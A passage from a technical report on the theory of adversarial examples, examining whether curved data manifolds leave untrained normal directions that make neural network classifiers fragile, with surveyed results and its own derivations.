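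The on-manifold errors in this dataset are also no closer than the off-manifold ones. The point halfway between the spheres is 0.15 from the inner one, so even an ideal classifier changes its label after a radial step shorter than 0.18. But that radial step, which is normal to the sphere, leads towards the other class, while the step along the sphere does not. The usual picture of normal and on-manifold perturbations is the reverse.

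### The regions a network assigns to each class

Salvatore and colleagues reject the off-manifold account as a full explanation, citing the on-manifold adversarial examples that Stutz and colleagues found. They look for the cause in the network's own classes instead of the data. Their term "perceptual manifold" means the set of all inputs to which a network assigns a given class with a probability above some high threshold, usually 0.9. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes the threshold. They then measure how many directions the samples fill, using the participation ratio

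(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²,

where the λ_j are the variances of the samples along their principal axes. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary along a single axis and equals the number of input coordinates if they vary equally along all axes.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a single class. They argue that a set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image, so a short perturbation is enough to enter it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower ratios, but even the most robust one's was about 250.

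They support the argument with a calculation in which the set is an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, the expected squared distance to it from a random input falls from about 500 to about 50. This large drop is in the expected direction, but 50 is still far more than the squared length of about 3 that the standard attack budget of 8/255 per pixel allows.

The measurements on trained networks raise another difficulty, which the paper does not discuss. If a network's outputs are continuous, the set of inputs above a threshold is open, so its dimension in the ordinary sense is 3,072 whether the network is robust or fragile. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread. The samples begin as noise that varies equally in every direction, and a fragile network needs only a small change to become confident, which leaves the noise almost intact. Part of the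 correlation between robustness and the ratio may therefore come from the sampling method. This reading fits one of the paper's controls, in which CLIP, a model that matches images with text, produced about the same ratio for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

Even if the measurements are right, they describe a trained network's regions but do not explain how training creates them. On a linear subspace, untrained weights could produce these regions, because such weights extend each class's region into directions the data never enter. The account would then be compatible with the 2023 theorems.

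### Features that interfere

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition inside the network causes adversarial examples. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works well when only a few features are active at once. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Raising one of them by 1 adds only 0.1 to the target. If the features are orthogonal in the input, raising all 100 by 0.1 is a perturbation of the same length, but it adds 1 to the target.

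They tested this on a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them. When they made the features rarer, superposition increased and so did the damage from an attack of fixed relative size, except for a dip where features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

The evidence from real networks is more indirect, because no method exists for setting how much superposition they have. Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18 image classifiers using sparse autoencoders, which are trained to represent a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained classifiers more accurately than that of standard ones, which suggests that adversarially trained classifiers have less superposition. They accept that other causes may also contribute to the difference.

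They do not discuss the data manifold, but their small network is relevant to curved data. When each of its 100 features is active a tenth of the time, a typical input has about 10 active features and lies in a 10-dimensional coordinate subspace. The other 90 features are normal directions at that input, and the attacks shown in the paper activate many features at once. But each of those 90 features is active in other inputs, so the data span all 100 dimensions and leave no direction untrained. The network's fragility off the data therefore comes from what it learned. This suggests that off-manifold fragility can occur without untrained weights, but it does not settle the open problem, because intersecting subspaces do not form a smooth manifold and the task is reconstruction instead of classification.

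### A framework for any smooth manifold

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) defines vulnerability without relying on the split. The data manifold M can be any compact C¹ submanifold, meaning that its tangent space varies continuously. For each x in M, φ(x) is the size of the smallest allowed perturbation that takes x to the decision boundary, where the analyst chooses which perturbations to allow and how to measure their size. The vulnerable mass at a budget b is the share of the data with φ(x) ≤ b.

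The central result, Theorem 8, describes how this mass grows when the budget rises by a small amount t. Under regularity assumptions, each part of M contributes an increase proportional to t^γ, with

γ = (q − s) / β.

Here q is the intrinsic dimension of M, s is the dimension of the set from which the newly vulnerable region spreads, and φ rises as the distance from that set to the power β. Near an ordinary smooth boundary, s = q − 1 and β = 1, so the mass grows in proportion to t.

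The spike classifier behaves very differently, though this application is not in Huang's paper. Its vulnerable region spreads from the spikes' edges, which are single points, so s = 0. The perturbation needed at a sideways distance a from a spike is √(a² + ε²/4). For small a, this rises with the square of a, so β = 2. With q = 1, the exponent is one half, and the mass grows like √t. In the example with 100 spikes, the vulnerable share rises from 1 percent to 100 percent as the budget increases from 0.050 to 0.051.

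The formula gives the right exponent here, but the theorem does not strictly apply, because it covers almost every budget and the jump occurs at one of the exceptions. This restriction is hard to avoid. The vulnerable mass can only increase with the budget, and an increasing function has a finite derivative almost everywhere, so exponents below 1 can occur only at exceptional budgets.

Huang describes the theory's scope as "structural rather than algorithmic". It takes the classifier as given and does not derive s or β from how a network was trained. The theory also requires φ to vary without jumps. This is an obstacle to expressing the open problem in its terms by allowing only normal perturbations, because under the spike classifier the normal distance jumps from 0.05 to 1 at the edge of every spike.

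### Why the split is still useful

The argument for studying normal perturbations separately is that they expose a particular kind of mistake. A large enough step along M can turn a 3 into an 8, and then the label should change. After a normal step shorter than the reach, x is still the nearest data point, so the data give no reason for a new label. A mixed step of length ε can move the nearest data point by up to 2ε, so a new label near the border between two classes is less clearly a mistake.

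The proof by Zhang and colleagues also supports the split, because it shows that every wrongly labelled point within the reach of M lies in a normal direction from its nearest data point. Either that data point is also wrongly labelled, or the wrongly labelled point is a normal adversarial perturbation of it. Errors on M and normal perturbations at all points of M therefore account for every adversarial example near M, and only a test that starts from x alone misses the mixed attack.

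This affects whether an answer to the open problem must cover every point x₀ or only most of them. If short normal perturbations change the label at most points of M, the network is vulnerable, and mixed attacks can only make it more so. Showing that a network is robust is harder, because short normal perturbations have to fail at essentially every point. For example, the spike classifier resists short normal perturbations at 99 percent of its points but is vulnerable to mixed attacks at every point.

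## Whether curvature removes the untrained directions

Whether a curved manifold leaves any weight components untrained depends on how many dimensions the training points span, not on the manifold's dimension. Open Problem 7.1 still appears unanswered. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites the 2023 paper but concerns random networks, not trained ones. The derivations below are elementary and unpublished, except those attributed to a named paper.

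### Small training sets and data inside a subspace

The subspace theorems already cover a curved data manifold M that lies in a proper subspace. Melamed and colleagues tested such a case with a three-layer network and random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space. Smaller initial weights in the first layer made the network more robust to attacks orthogonal to the data's subspace and to unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on its robustness to attacks within the subspace. The sphere's radial direction is normal to the sphere but lies within that subspace, so small initial weights may not protect against every normal perturbation.

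The theorems need only a subspace P that contains the training points and x₀. For a small training set, such a P can leave many orthogonal directions whatever the shape of M. Take the span of the r training points, x₀ and the q tangent directions at x₀. Its dimension is at most r + q + 1, so the number of directions orthogonal to it satisfies

ℓ ≥ d − r − q − 1.

These directions stay untrained and are normal to M at x₀. Both theorems therefore apply with this ℓ, however sharply M bends, as long as the choice of x₀ does not depend on the initial weights.

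Suppose someone trains a network on 10,000 colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels (d = 150,528), and the data have intrinsic dimension 50. Then ℓ is at least 140,477, and Theorem 5.1 covers networks of up to 196 neurons. The argument fails for the standard benchmarks because they have too many images relative to their input dimension. MNIST has 60,000 training images in 784 dimensions and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 in 3,072, so the lower bound on ℓ is negative for both.

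A large training set can still span less than the whole space. Liu, He and Tsai (2023), in *Linear Regression on Manifold Structured Data*, found that 1,032 MNIST images of the digit 2 span only about 534 of the 784 dimensions. That leaves about 250 directions, or 234 after subtracting enough for x₀, its tangent space and the average image. For a network trained only on these images, Theorem 4.1 guarantees a normal gradient of at least 0.27 if half the neurons are active, with a failure probability below one in a million. Theorem 5.1 gives no guarantee here, because it requires ℓ to be at least 258 even for two neurons.

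The full MNIST dataset also has at least one direction with essentially no variation. He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, report that the dataset's largest variance is about 5 × 10¹⁶ times its smallest, so the smallest is indistinguishable from rounding error. They trained a classifier to 98.14 percent test accuracy and then altered its first-layer weights along that direction. The classifier's output for an image of a 2 stayed the same until they also moved the image along that direction.

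### A curve that leaves no direction untrained

Other manifolds leave no untrained directions at all. Consider the curve

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos nt, sin nt)

in d = 2n dimensions. It has intrinsic dimension 1, so at every point d − 1 directions are normal to it. A direction orthogonal to a set of points on the curve corresponds to a sum of the form Σ (a_j cos jt + b_j sin jt) that is zero at each of those points. Unless all its coefficients are zero, such a sum has at most 2n zeros in one period. Any d + 1 distinct points on the curve therefore span the whole space. In 784 dimensions, 785 training points are enough to make ℓ zero, and then the subspace theorems guarantee nothing about any of the 783 normal directions.

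The curve does not have to bend sharply for this to happen. For d = 784, every point is about 19.8 from the origin, the radius of curvature is about 14.8 and the reach is about 13. Low dimension and a large reach therefore do not guarantee untrained directions. Points spread evenly along the curve also have the same variance in all 784 directions, so no direction is nearly flat. A network trained on this curve could still be fragile, but the known proof of fragility does not apply to it.

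However, the curve is very long (about 28,000), and a limit on length would change the result. If a closed curve of length V has a radius of curvature of at least ρ and is cut into arcs of length δ, each arc stays within δ²/(8ρ) of the chord between its ends. The whole curve therefore lies within distance a of a subspace with about V/√(8ρa) dimensions. With V = 100, ρ = 13 and a = 0.1, 32 dimensions are enough, which leaves 752 directions in which the data hardly vary.

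The same argument works for manifolds of higher dimension, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with q. For q = 12 it would usually exceed 784. A limit on volume and curvature therefore guarantees nearly flat directions for short curves and small surfaces, but not for more complicated manifolds, which may include those of images.

### Data close to a subspace

Suppose every training point lies within a distance a of a subspace P, as the points of the bent rim lie within a of the horizontal plane. Each training point now adds a small amount to the part of w_i orthogonal to P. In the update formula, the output weight has size 1/√m and the factor c_ij is at most 1, so one point contributes at most sa/√m in a step of size s. After T steps with r points, the orthogonal part of each weight vector has moved by at most sTra/√m. The gradient sums over k active neurons with output weights of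 size 1/√m. Its part orthogonal to P therefore differs from what the initial weights alone would give by at most

(k/m) · sTra.

For a fixed amount of training, this bound goes to zero as a goes to zero. Slight bending can therefore remove a large orthogonal gradient only over many training steps.

The bound is very conservative. In the network for million-pixel images, the typical normal gradient is 0.5 when half the neurons are active. If training takes 10,000 steps of size 0.1 on the average loss, which removes the factor r, the change is at most 500a. For this bound to be below 0.1, every image would have to lie within 0.0002 of P, although the images have length 1,000. Rounding a single pixel to one of 256 brightness levels can move an image about ten times as far. MNIST is far from flat enough. The 153 components that hold 95 percent of its variance leave out 5 percent, so a typical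 image's distance from their subspace is about 22 percent of the data's overall spread.

The true change may be much smaller, because the bound assumes that all training points push the weights in the same direction at full strength. Two points on the same side of P with opposite labels push a neuron in opposite directions, and a point's push weakens as the network learns its label. The change can therefore be large only if the labels are consistently related to which side of P the points lie on.

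The manifold's tangent space at x₀ may also be slightly tilted relative to P. To make the perturbation exactly normal to M, we can discard up to q of the ℓ directions, which leaves most of them when ℓ is much larger than q.

### When the active neurons depend on the initial weights

Nearly flat data pose a second difficulty for Theorem 4.1. Its proof requires the set of active neurons to be independent of the orthogonal components ŵ_i of the initial weights. If the data lie slightly off P, these components affect the network's outputs and therefore later updates. Over many steps, training could in principle produce a set of active neurons whose orthogonal components largely cancel.

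A lower bound that holds for every possible set of active neurons avoids this problem. Arrange the initial components ŵ_i as the columns of a matrix with ℓ rows and m columns. The sum over active neurons is this matrix times a vector of length √(k/m), so its length is at least √(k/m) times the matrix's smallest singular value. A standard result on Gaussian matrices puts that value above (√ℓ − √m − t)/√d with probability at least 1 − e^(−t²/2), for any t > 0. After training, the part of the gradient orthogonal to P therefore has length at least

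√(k/m) · (√ℓ − √m − t)/√d − (k/m) · sTra.

In the million-pixel example, with 500 neurons and t = 10, the first term is 0.48, close to the typical value of 0.5. Allowing for any set of active neurons lowers the term only slightly here because ℓ is a thousand times m.

If m is as large as ℓ, the first term is no longer positive. Counting the possible sets gives a better result. There are at most 2^m of them, and for each one the probability that its sum is shorter than a fraction f of its typical length is at most (f√e)^ℓ. For large ℓ, every nonempty set therefore keeps, with high probability, a fraction of its typical length just below

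0.61 · 2^(−m/ℓ).

That is about 30 percent when m = ℓ and about 2 percent when m = 5ℓ. Dependence between the active neurons and the initial weights is therefore a serious obstacle only for networks much wider than ℓ.

Theorem 5.1 does not need this repair. Its perturbation sums over all neurons, active or not, and its estimates hold for every neuron at once. Training affects the argument only through the number of opposing active neurons, the output N(x₀) and the movement of the weights. If sTra stays below about 0.09√(ℓ/d) and the network still satisfies the width condition, a perturbation at most twice as long as the original still changes the label.

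### Why slight curvature can be worse than none

These bounds limit how far training can move the weights, but not in which direction. A small regression problem shows that slight curvature can make a model more sensitive in the normal direction than flat data would.

Suppose the data are points (t, κt²/2) in the plane, with t spread evenly between −1 and 1. This curve has curvature κ at the origin, where its normal direction is vertical. The target is bt + ct², and the model is linear, w₁x + w₂y. On the curve, t² equals 2y/κ, so the model can fit the target exactly with w₁ = b and w₂ = 2c/κ. The normal coefficient w₂ therefore has to be larger when the curve is flatter.

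Gradient descent on half the mean squared error approaches this solution at a speed that depends on κ. Because t is spread symmetrically around zero, the equations for w₁ and w₂ separate. If w₂ starts at zero, then after T steps of size s it is approximately

w₂ = (2c/κ) · (1 − e^(−κ²sT/20)).

The limit is proportional to 1/κ, but the rate is proportional to κ². With c = 1 and s = 0.1, the normal coefficient changes as follows.

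| Curvature κ | 2,000 steps | 20,000 steps | 200,000 steps | Limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 19 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 12.6 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

When κ = 0.1, w₂ eventually reaches 20, and a vertical step of 0.05 then changes the prediction by 1. For a given amount of training, w₂ is largest, at about 0.29c√(sT), when the curvature is about 5/√(sT). Longer training therefore increases the worst-case sensitivity and shifts it towards flatter curves.

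Liu and colleagues derived the limit for a general smooth target g and a small piece of the curve. In the notation used here, the normal coefficient is approximately

∂g/∂y + (1/κ) · ∂²g/∂x²,

with both derivatives taken at the origin. (They write κ for half the curvature.) The first term is the target's true slope in the normal direction, and curvature adds the second. In one of their simulations the true slope was 4, but the regression returned 24.

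A manifold with more dimensions can avoid such large coefficients. For a hypersurface, which has only one normal direction, their formula replaces the second term with

Σ κ_i (∂²g/∂x_i²) / Σ κ_i²,

where the κ_i are the curvatures in the different tangent directions. If one of them is large, the denominator is large as well. With curvatures of 1 and 0.01 and second derivatives of 2, the added coefficient is about 2, whereas a curve with curvature 0.01 alone would give 200. The cost is that the linear model no longer fits the target well in the flatter direction.

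High codimension has the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues show that the regression can have infinitely many solutions if the manifold is flat in any of its normal directions, and note that a finite reach does not rule this out. To second order, a manifold of dimension q can bend into at most q(q + 1)/2 normal directions at a point. A 12-dimensional manifold in 784 dimensions can therefore bend into at most 78 of its 772 normal directions, which leaves it flat, to second order, in at least 694 at every point. Data near x₀ therefore barely constrain most of the weights an attacker at x₀ could exploit. The effect of training on those weights depends mainly on more distant parts of M.

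Liu and colleagues also tested slight bending on MNIST images of the digit 2. They projected the images onto 534 dimensions and then bent them into the other 250 with random quadratic terms. As they reduced the size of these terms from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹², the length of the weight vector rose from 92 to about 768,000. The error on the data did not change, but the error at points moved off the data in the normal directions rose from about 2,600 to 1.3 million.

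These are exact least-squares solutions. The number of steps gradient descent needs to reach them grows as the inverse square of the bending, so no practical run would reach the most extreme one. An optimiser that corrects for differences in variance could reach it much faster. Such an optimiser made networks more robust in the follow-up experiments by Haldar and colleagues, but here it would produce the large normal coefficient sooner.

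### How far the regression applies to networks

Liu and colleagues justify studying linear regression by noting that a ReLU network is linear on each of many small regions, so within a region it might behave like their regression. The exact solution has the same normal coefficient whatever the region's size, but gradient descent takes much longer to reach it when the region is small. If t runs from −L to L, the exponent in the formula for w₂ becomes −κ²L⁴sT/20. With κ = 0.1 and L = 0.1, getting most of the way to the limit takes about 200 million steps of size 0.1. The linear pieces of a network also share weights, so training cannot fit each one separately.

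A linear model must use the normal coordinate to fit the target, because none of its other inputs produces ct² on the curve. A ReLU network can instead bend its output along the curve, which requires much smaller weights when κ is small. Nobody has proved which solution gradient descent reaches on a general curved manifold. When normal displacements help identify the label, as with the clusters on shifted flat pieces studied by Haldar and colleagues, the max-margin limit can give them weight.

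The regression therefore shows that slight curvature can create a large normal gradient, though it doesn't establish that this happens in networks. It also shows that bending a flat manifold doesn't always make a model safer. Curvature lets training change the normal weights, but fitting the labels may require making them large.

### Depth

The theorems for subspaces cover two-layer networks. For ReLU networks of any depth trained with squared loss on data in a linear subspace, He and colleagues proved that gradient descent leaves the component of the first-layer weights orthogonal to the subspace unchanged. But later layers can increase or reduce the effect of that component on the output.

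He et al. calculated this effect for linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no ReLU between them. Such a network has one overall coefficient for each input coordinate. On flat data, the normal coefficients grow or shrink as training makes the tangential ones larger or smaller overall. Small initial weights usually have to grow for the network to fit the data, so extra layers tend to amplify the normal coefficients.

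The size of the effect follows from their equations, although they do not state it in this form. If the normal coefficients are much smaller than the tangential ones and the tangential ones grow by a factor G, the normal ones grow by about G^((D−1)/D), where D is the number of weight matrices. This growth weakens the protection that small initial weights provide. Making the initial overall coefficients 100 times smaller reduces the final normal coefficient 100-fold with one matrix, 10-fold with two and only 1.6-fold with ten. ReLU networks may behave differently.

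### Noise in the normal directions

Noise also moves data off a subspace, but its effect on the normal weights is usually the opposite of curvature's. In a regression with one normal direction, centred data and no correlation between the normal and tangential coordinates, the normal coefficient tends to

covariance of the target and the normal displacement / variance of the normal displacement,

at a speed proportional to the variance. On the curve, the displacement and part of the target both depend on t². Their covariance is proportional to κ and the variance to κ², which gives a limit proportional to 1/κ. Random noise is unrelated to the target, so with enough data the covariance is close to zero and the normal coefficient shrinks.

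He et al. proved this for linear networks trained on a flat subspace. With noise of standard deviation σ in the normal directions and n training points, the normal coefficients at the solution are at most of order 1/(σ√n). With too few points, the noise correlates with the target by chance, and a small σ then makes the coefficients large, much as slight curvature does. Training time is also of order 1/σ², although their analysis suggests that small batches can shorten it.

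ReLU networks needed more data than linear networks to gain the same stability. He and colleagues measured the squared change in the output when inputs moved off the subspace. In linear networks it falls as 1/n, but in ReLU networks with two to six layers it fell only as about n^(−0.33) to n^(−0.46). At an exponent of −0.4, halving the squared change takes almost six times as much data, instead of twice as much. The exponent did not depend noticeably on the codimension, which ranged from 1 to 10.

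Noise can also counteract the effect of curvature. In the simulation where the regression returned a coefficient of 24 instead of 4, Liu and colleagues added vertical noise to the points. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 lowered the coefficient to 5.63, and 0.002 lowered it to 4.43. The curve rises by only 0.001 over the range of the data, so the noise has to be about as large as the bending to counteract its effect.

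For a general curved manifold M, He and colleagues describe the function that a network should learn from training with normal noise. They move each training point a random distance along its normal space, always by less than the reach, and keep its label. Each noisy point then has a unique nearest point on M, so the best possible fit gives every point in the surrounding tube the same output as its nearest point on M. That function has no normal gradient anywhere on M. This argument concerns the training objective and doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches that function, and the experiments suggest that ReLU networks may need a great deal of data.

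The method also requires knowing the normal directions. If they are unknown, one can add noise in every direction, but the part along M blurs the labels and reduces accuracy. Noise larger than the reach can give conflicting labels to the same input, because a point that far from M may be just as close to an example of the other class.

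## Whether a large normal gradient means a small label-changing perturbation

Whether a large normal gradient comes from the initial weights or from fitting a curved manifold, it only gives the rate at which the output changes at the start of a step. A network of three neurons, constructed here as an illustration, shows how misleading that rate can be. The data lie on the horizontal axis of the plane, and the network is

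N(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁) − Gσ(x₂ + x₁/(4G)) + Gσ(x₂ − x₁/(4G)).

At the point (1, 0), the output is 0.75 and its slope in the vertical direction, which is normal to the data, is −G. With G = 100, an upward step of 0.0025 lowers the output to 0.5. The third neuron then switches on and cancels any further change from the second, so the output stays at 0.5. If the slope stayed constant, the output would reach zero after a step of 0.0075. A downward step only raises the output, so no vertical step changes the label.

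### How far the network has to stay linear

A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and within each region it is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, use this to state a sufficient condition. Let ν be the distance from x to the edge of its region, and μ the distance from x to the nearest input with a different true label. If both are larger than

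|N(x)| / ‖∇N(x)‖,

then a step just over this length against the gradient changes the network's label and leaves the true label alone. The proof is short: inside the region the output moves towards zero at the constant rate ‖∇N(x)‖.

The same argument works for normal steps. If p is the length of the normal gradient, the step needed to reach the decision boundary is |N(x)|/p. The network has to be affine only along that step, and the reach replaces μ. In the three-neuron example, the step needed is 0.0075, but the affine region ends after 0.0025.

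For wide networks this criterion is much too strict. The earlier network for million-pixel images has 500 neurons, an output of 1 and a normal gradient of 0.5, so the linear estimate of the step is 2. If the neurons' inputs at x₀ follow roughly a standard normal distribution, as they do before training, the edge of the region is only about 0.0025 away in the nearest direction, and even along the normal step the first neuron switches after about 0.2. By the end of the step about 9 neurons have switched off, but their inputs were already close to zero, so they contributed little and the output falls by about 0.98 instead of 1. These figures are this report's own calculation, not a published result. A useful criterion therefore has to allow some neurons to switch.

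Petersen and Zech also give a converse. If the network's output changes by at most C per unit of distance, no perturbation shorter than |N(x)|/C can change the label. The bound C must hold at every input or, in a local version, at every point within some distance of x, not only at x.

### A sphere that resists every normal perturbation

Consider next a sphere of dimension d − 1 and radius R, centred at the origin. It is curved everywhere, and its only normal direction at any point is the radial one. A ReLU network without biases satisfies

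N(cx) = cN(x) for every c > 0,

because scaling the input scales the input of every neuron by the same factor. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, prove this for convolutional networks too, and conclude that multiplying an image by a positive number never changes the predicted class.

A radial step shorter than R turns x into cx for some positive c, so it cannot change the label, whatever the labels, training method, width or depth. (The application to normal perturbations is this report's, not their paper's.) The reach of the sphere is also R, so no normal perturbation short enough to count as a clear mistake changes the label. This is a counterexample to any claim that curved data always produce short label-changing normal perturbations, and it covers the bias-free network of the 2023 theorems.

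The normal gradient can still be arbitrarily large. Differentiating N(cx) = cN(x) with respect to c gives ∇N(x) · x = N(x), so the normal gradient has length |N(x)|/R. If the output is 100R, the normal gradient is 100. But the linear estimate |N(x)|/p is always R, the distance to the centre. One therefore cannot judge the size of a label-changing perturbation from the normal gradient without comparing it with the output.

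This does not make the network robust, because an attacker who moves along the sphere may still find a label change nearby. A perturbed input x + δ has the same label as the point of the sphere in the same direction from the origin, so for this manifold every successful attack corresponds to one that moves along the sphere.

The counterexample requires a network without biases, because a bias is equivalent to an extra input coordinate fixed at 1, which an attacker cannot rescale. When Geng and colleagues multiplied ImageNet test images by 0.05, the accuracy of a ResNet50 with biases fell from 75 percent to 22 percent, while the version without biases stayed at 74 percent. A network with biases can therefore change its label along a radius.

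It also depends on the sphere filling all available dimensions. A sphere of dimension q spans only q + 1 dimensions, which leaves d − q − 1 directions orthogonal to all the data. With q = 28 and d = 784, there are 755 such directions, and Theorem 4.1 gives a normal gradient of at least 0.49 if half the neurons are active. The radial direction is still safe, but it is only one of 756 normal directions. The same applies to any manifold on a sphere around the origin, such as a set of images scaled to a common length. A bias-free network is robust to radial steps there but may be fragile in all the other normal directions.

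### No direction is normal everywhere

In the flat case, a single direction v changes the label at every point of P that has enough active neurons of the opposing sign. On a curved manifold M, usually no single direction is normal at every point. If v is normal to M everywhere and M is connected, then v · x is constant on M, because every movement along M is orthogonal to v. M therefore lies in a hyperplane. The bent rim lies in no plane, so any exactly normal attack on it has to vary from point to point.

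Lying in a hyperplane is also not enough for the flat theorem to apply. If c is not zero, as for a circle lifted above the horizontal plane, every training point has a component along v, and training changes the weights in that direction. If M has several pieces, c can differ between them. Then v is normal to M everywhere, but the component along v may also help predict the label, as the offsets do in the clusters studied by Haldar and colleagues.

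Directions that are almost normal everywhere do exist, though, when the codimension is high. At each point of M, the squared lengths of the tangent parts of d orthonormal directions add up to q. Averaged over M and over the directions, the tangent part is therefore q/d of the squared length, and at least one fixed direction does no worse than this average. For q = 12 and d = 784 that is 1.5 percent. On the curve from the previous section, which spans all 784 dimensions, the average tangent part is below 0.4 percent for every fixed direction. (These calculations are also made here.)

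The turning of the normal space is therefore a smaller obstacle than it first appears. A bigger one is that the effect of a perturbation is harder to predict. In the flat theorem, the untrained weights determined v's effect on every neuron, but they are not guaranteed to do so for a nearly normal direction on a curved manifold.

### Perturbations confined to a chosen subspace

*Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) develops a general theory of when a subspace V contains adversarial perturbations. The theory was motivated by the success of attacks that query a network without access to its weights. One such attack fools ImageNet classifiers more than 98 percent of the time by changing as few as 1,665 random coordinates out of about 150,000. The paper defines the fooling rate of V as the share of positively classified inputs that some step in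 V, of length at most ε, turns negative.

The first condition, on alignment, requires the gradient's projection onto V to be at least α times as long as the gradient itself for all but a share δ of the inputs. A random subspace of dimension k achieves an α of nearly √(k/d). For a linear classifier and Gaussian data in 10,000 dimensions, perturbations of length at most 10 within a random 100-dimensional subspace can fool the classifier on about 68 percent of inputs, although a typical input has length 100.

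The second condition is on smoothness. The gradient must have length at least β, except at a share γ of the inputs, and must change by no more than θ over any step up to some length B. If α > θ/β and ε is at most B, their Theorem 5 gives

fooling rate ≥ share of inputs with |N(x)|/‖∇N(x)‖ ≤ (α − θ/β)ε, minus δ + γ.

This relaxes the affine-piece criterion in the right way by letting the gradient jump as neurons switch, provided the jumps stay small in total. Their Theorem 3 is a version for networks whose gradient changes at a bounded rate. It also limits the budget, and they show that this limit cannot be dropped. For example, suppose the negative region is a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin of the plane and V is the horizontal direction. At the point (1, 2) the gradient has a horizontal part, but the horizontal line through that point misses the disc.

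Dohmatob and colleagues can establish these conditions only for networks that training has barely changed. In this "lazy regime", each weight vector moves by at most a fraction of order 1/√m of its initial length. For two-layer ReLU networks in this regime with data on the sphere of radius √d, Wang and colleagues (2022) had shown that the output is bounded, the gradient is bounded away from zero, and the gradient changes by at most a constant over steps of constant length. Theorem 5 then applies with those constants. In the corollary, Dohmatob and colleagues also claim a fooling rate of at least 1 − δ once ε reaches the largest possible value of |N(x)|/‖∇N(x)‖. But Theorem 5 requires ε to be larger than that by a factor of 1/(α − θ/β), and the corollary includes no check that α exceeds θ/β.

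Another corollary covers deeper networks with random hidden weights and a trained output layer. It requires every layer, including the input, to have a width of at least order (log d_max)^(40M), where M is the number of layers and d_max is the largest width. For M = 2 and d_max = 1,000, this is about 10⁶⁷, so the result is purely asymptotic.

The normal space does not fit these theorems directly, because V is the same for all inputs while the normal space turns. The proofs, however, treat each input separately and use V only at that input. We can therefore put in the normal space at x. If the normal gradient has length p and changes by at most θ along the step, with θ < p, then a normal step just over

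|N(x)| / (p − θ)

changes the label, provided that the gradient bound holds that far. (This adaptation is not in the paper.) For the result to be a clear mistake, the step must also be shorter than the reach. So an extension to curved manifolds needs an upper bound on the output, an upper bound on θ and a lower bound on p. In the flat case the untrained weights supply the bound on p, which is exactly what a curved manifold may take away.

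The following sketch avoids this problem in the lazy regime and is new as far as the literature discussed here shows. Let k be the number of neurons active at a fixed point x of M. Before training, the parts of the weights orthogonal to x are independent of which neurons are active at x, and the normal space contains at least d − q − 1 directions orthogonal to x. The initial normal gradient therefore has a length of at least about √(k/m) · √((d − q − 1)/d), regardless of M's curvature. If training moves each weight vector by at most C/√m, it changes the sum over these k neurons by at most Ck/m. When half the neurons are active and the codimension is close to d, the lower bound on the initial normal gradient is about 0.71 and the upper bound on the change is C/2.

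So if C is well below 1.4, the normal gradient persists on any manifold of high codimension, curved or not. For the full sphere, d − q − 1 is zero and the argument gives no guarantee, which is correct. The argument is only a sketch because it ignores neurons that training switches on or off at x. It also doesn't cover networks whose weights change a lot, and Dohmatob and colleagues write that extending their theory to fully trained networks would probably need new tools.

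They did test trained networks, including a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and the measured fooling rates stayed above the lower bounds. But for the random-subspace tests, they computed those bounds with θ = 0 and B = ∞, as if the networks were exactly linear. The agreement supports treating these networks as approximately linear, but it doesn't show that they meet the theorem's conditions.

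### Near-linearity at an intermediate scale

*MALT*, by Melamed and colleagues, proves near-linearity for flat data at an intermediate scale, called mesoscopic, where adversarial examples lie. The paper follows Bubeck and colleagues in distinguishing this scale from two others. Over microscopic distances no neuron switches on or off, so a ReLU network is exactly linear, while over macroscopic distances it is highly non-linear.

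Their activation function has a slope of at least b > 0 that changes at a rate of at most L. In the notation used here, with ℓ directions orthogonal to the data, their Theorem 4.1 states that with probability at least 1 − δ, a step of length t in those directions changes the normal gradient by at most

20Lt · (√(log(m/δ)/ℓ) + log(1/δ)/m).

Theorem 4.2 bounds the normal gradient from below by roughly b. The proof gives b√(ℓ/d), which is of the same order if ℓ is a fixed fraction of d. When ℓ and m are both large, the change is small compared with the gradient for any t much smaller than √ℓ.

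The constants make this weaker than it sounds. For example, suppose a million-pixel input has ℓ = m = 500,000 and the network uses a smoothed leaky ReLU with b = 0.1 and L = 0.225. For δ = 0.01, the gradient is at least 0.07 and the bound on the change is about 0.027t. The bound reaches 0.07 at t = 2.6, which is far below √ℓ ≈ 707. With these numbers, the formula |N(x)|/(p − θ) guarantees a changed label only when |N(x)| is below about 0.05.

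Both proofs use flatness at the first step because they rely on the untrained weight components. These components are still random and independent, so the changes in the individual neurons' contributions largely cancel. On a curved manifold that spans the whole space, training has altered the weights in every direction, and the cancellation is no longer guaranteed.

But near-linearity can do without it. The following bound is a short derivation made here, for two-layer networks with output weights ±1/√m. Let S be the largest singular value of the matrix whose rows are the trained weight vectors. A step v changes the slope at neuron i by at most L|w_i · v|, so

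‖∇N(x) − ∇N(x + v)‖ ≤ (LS²/√m) · ‖v‖.

This holds for any data and any training method. Combined with the argument behind Theorem 3 of Dohmatob and colleagues, it shows that if

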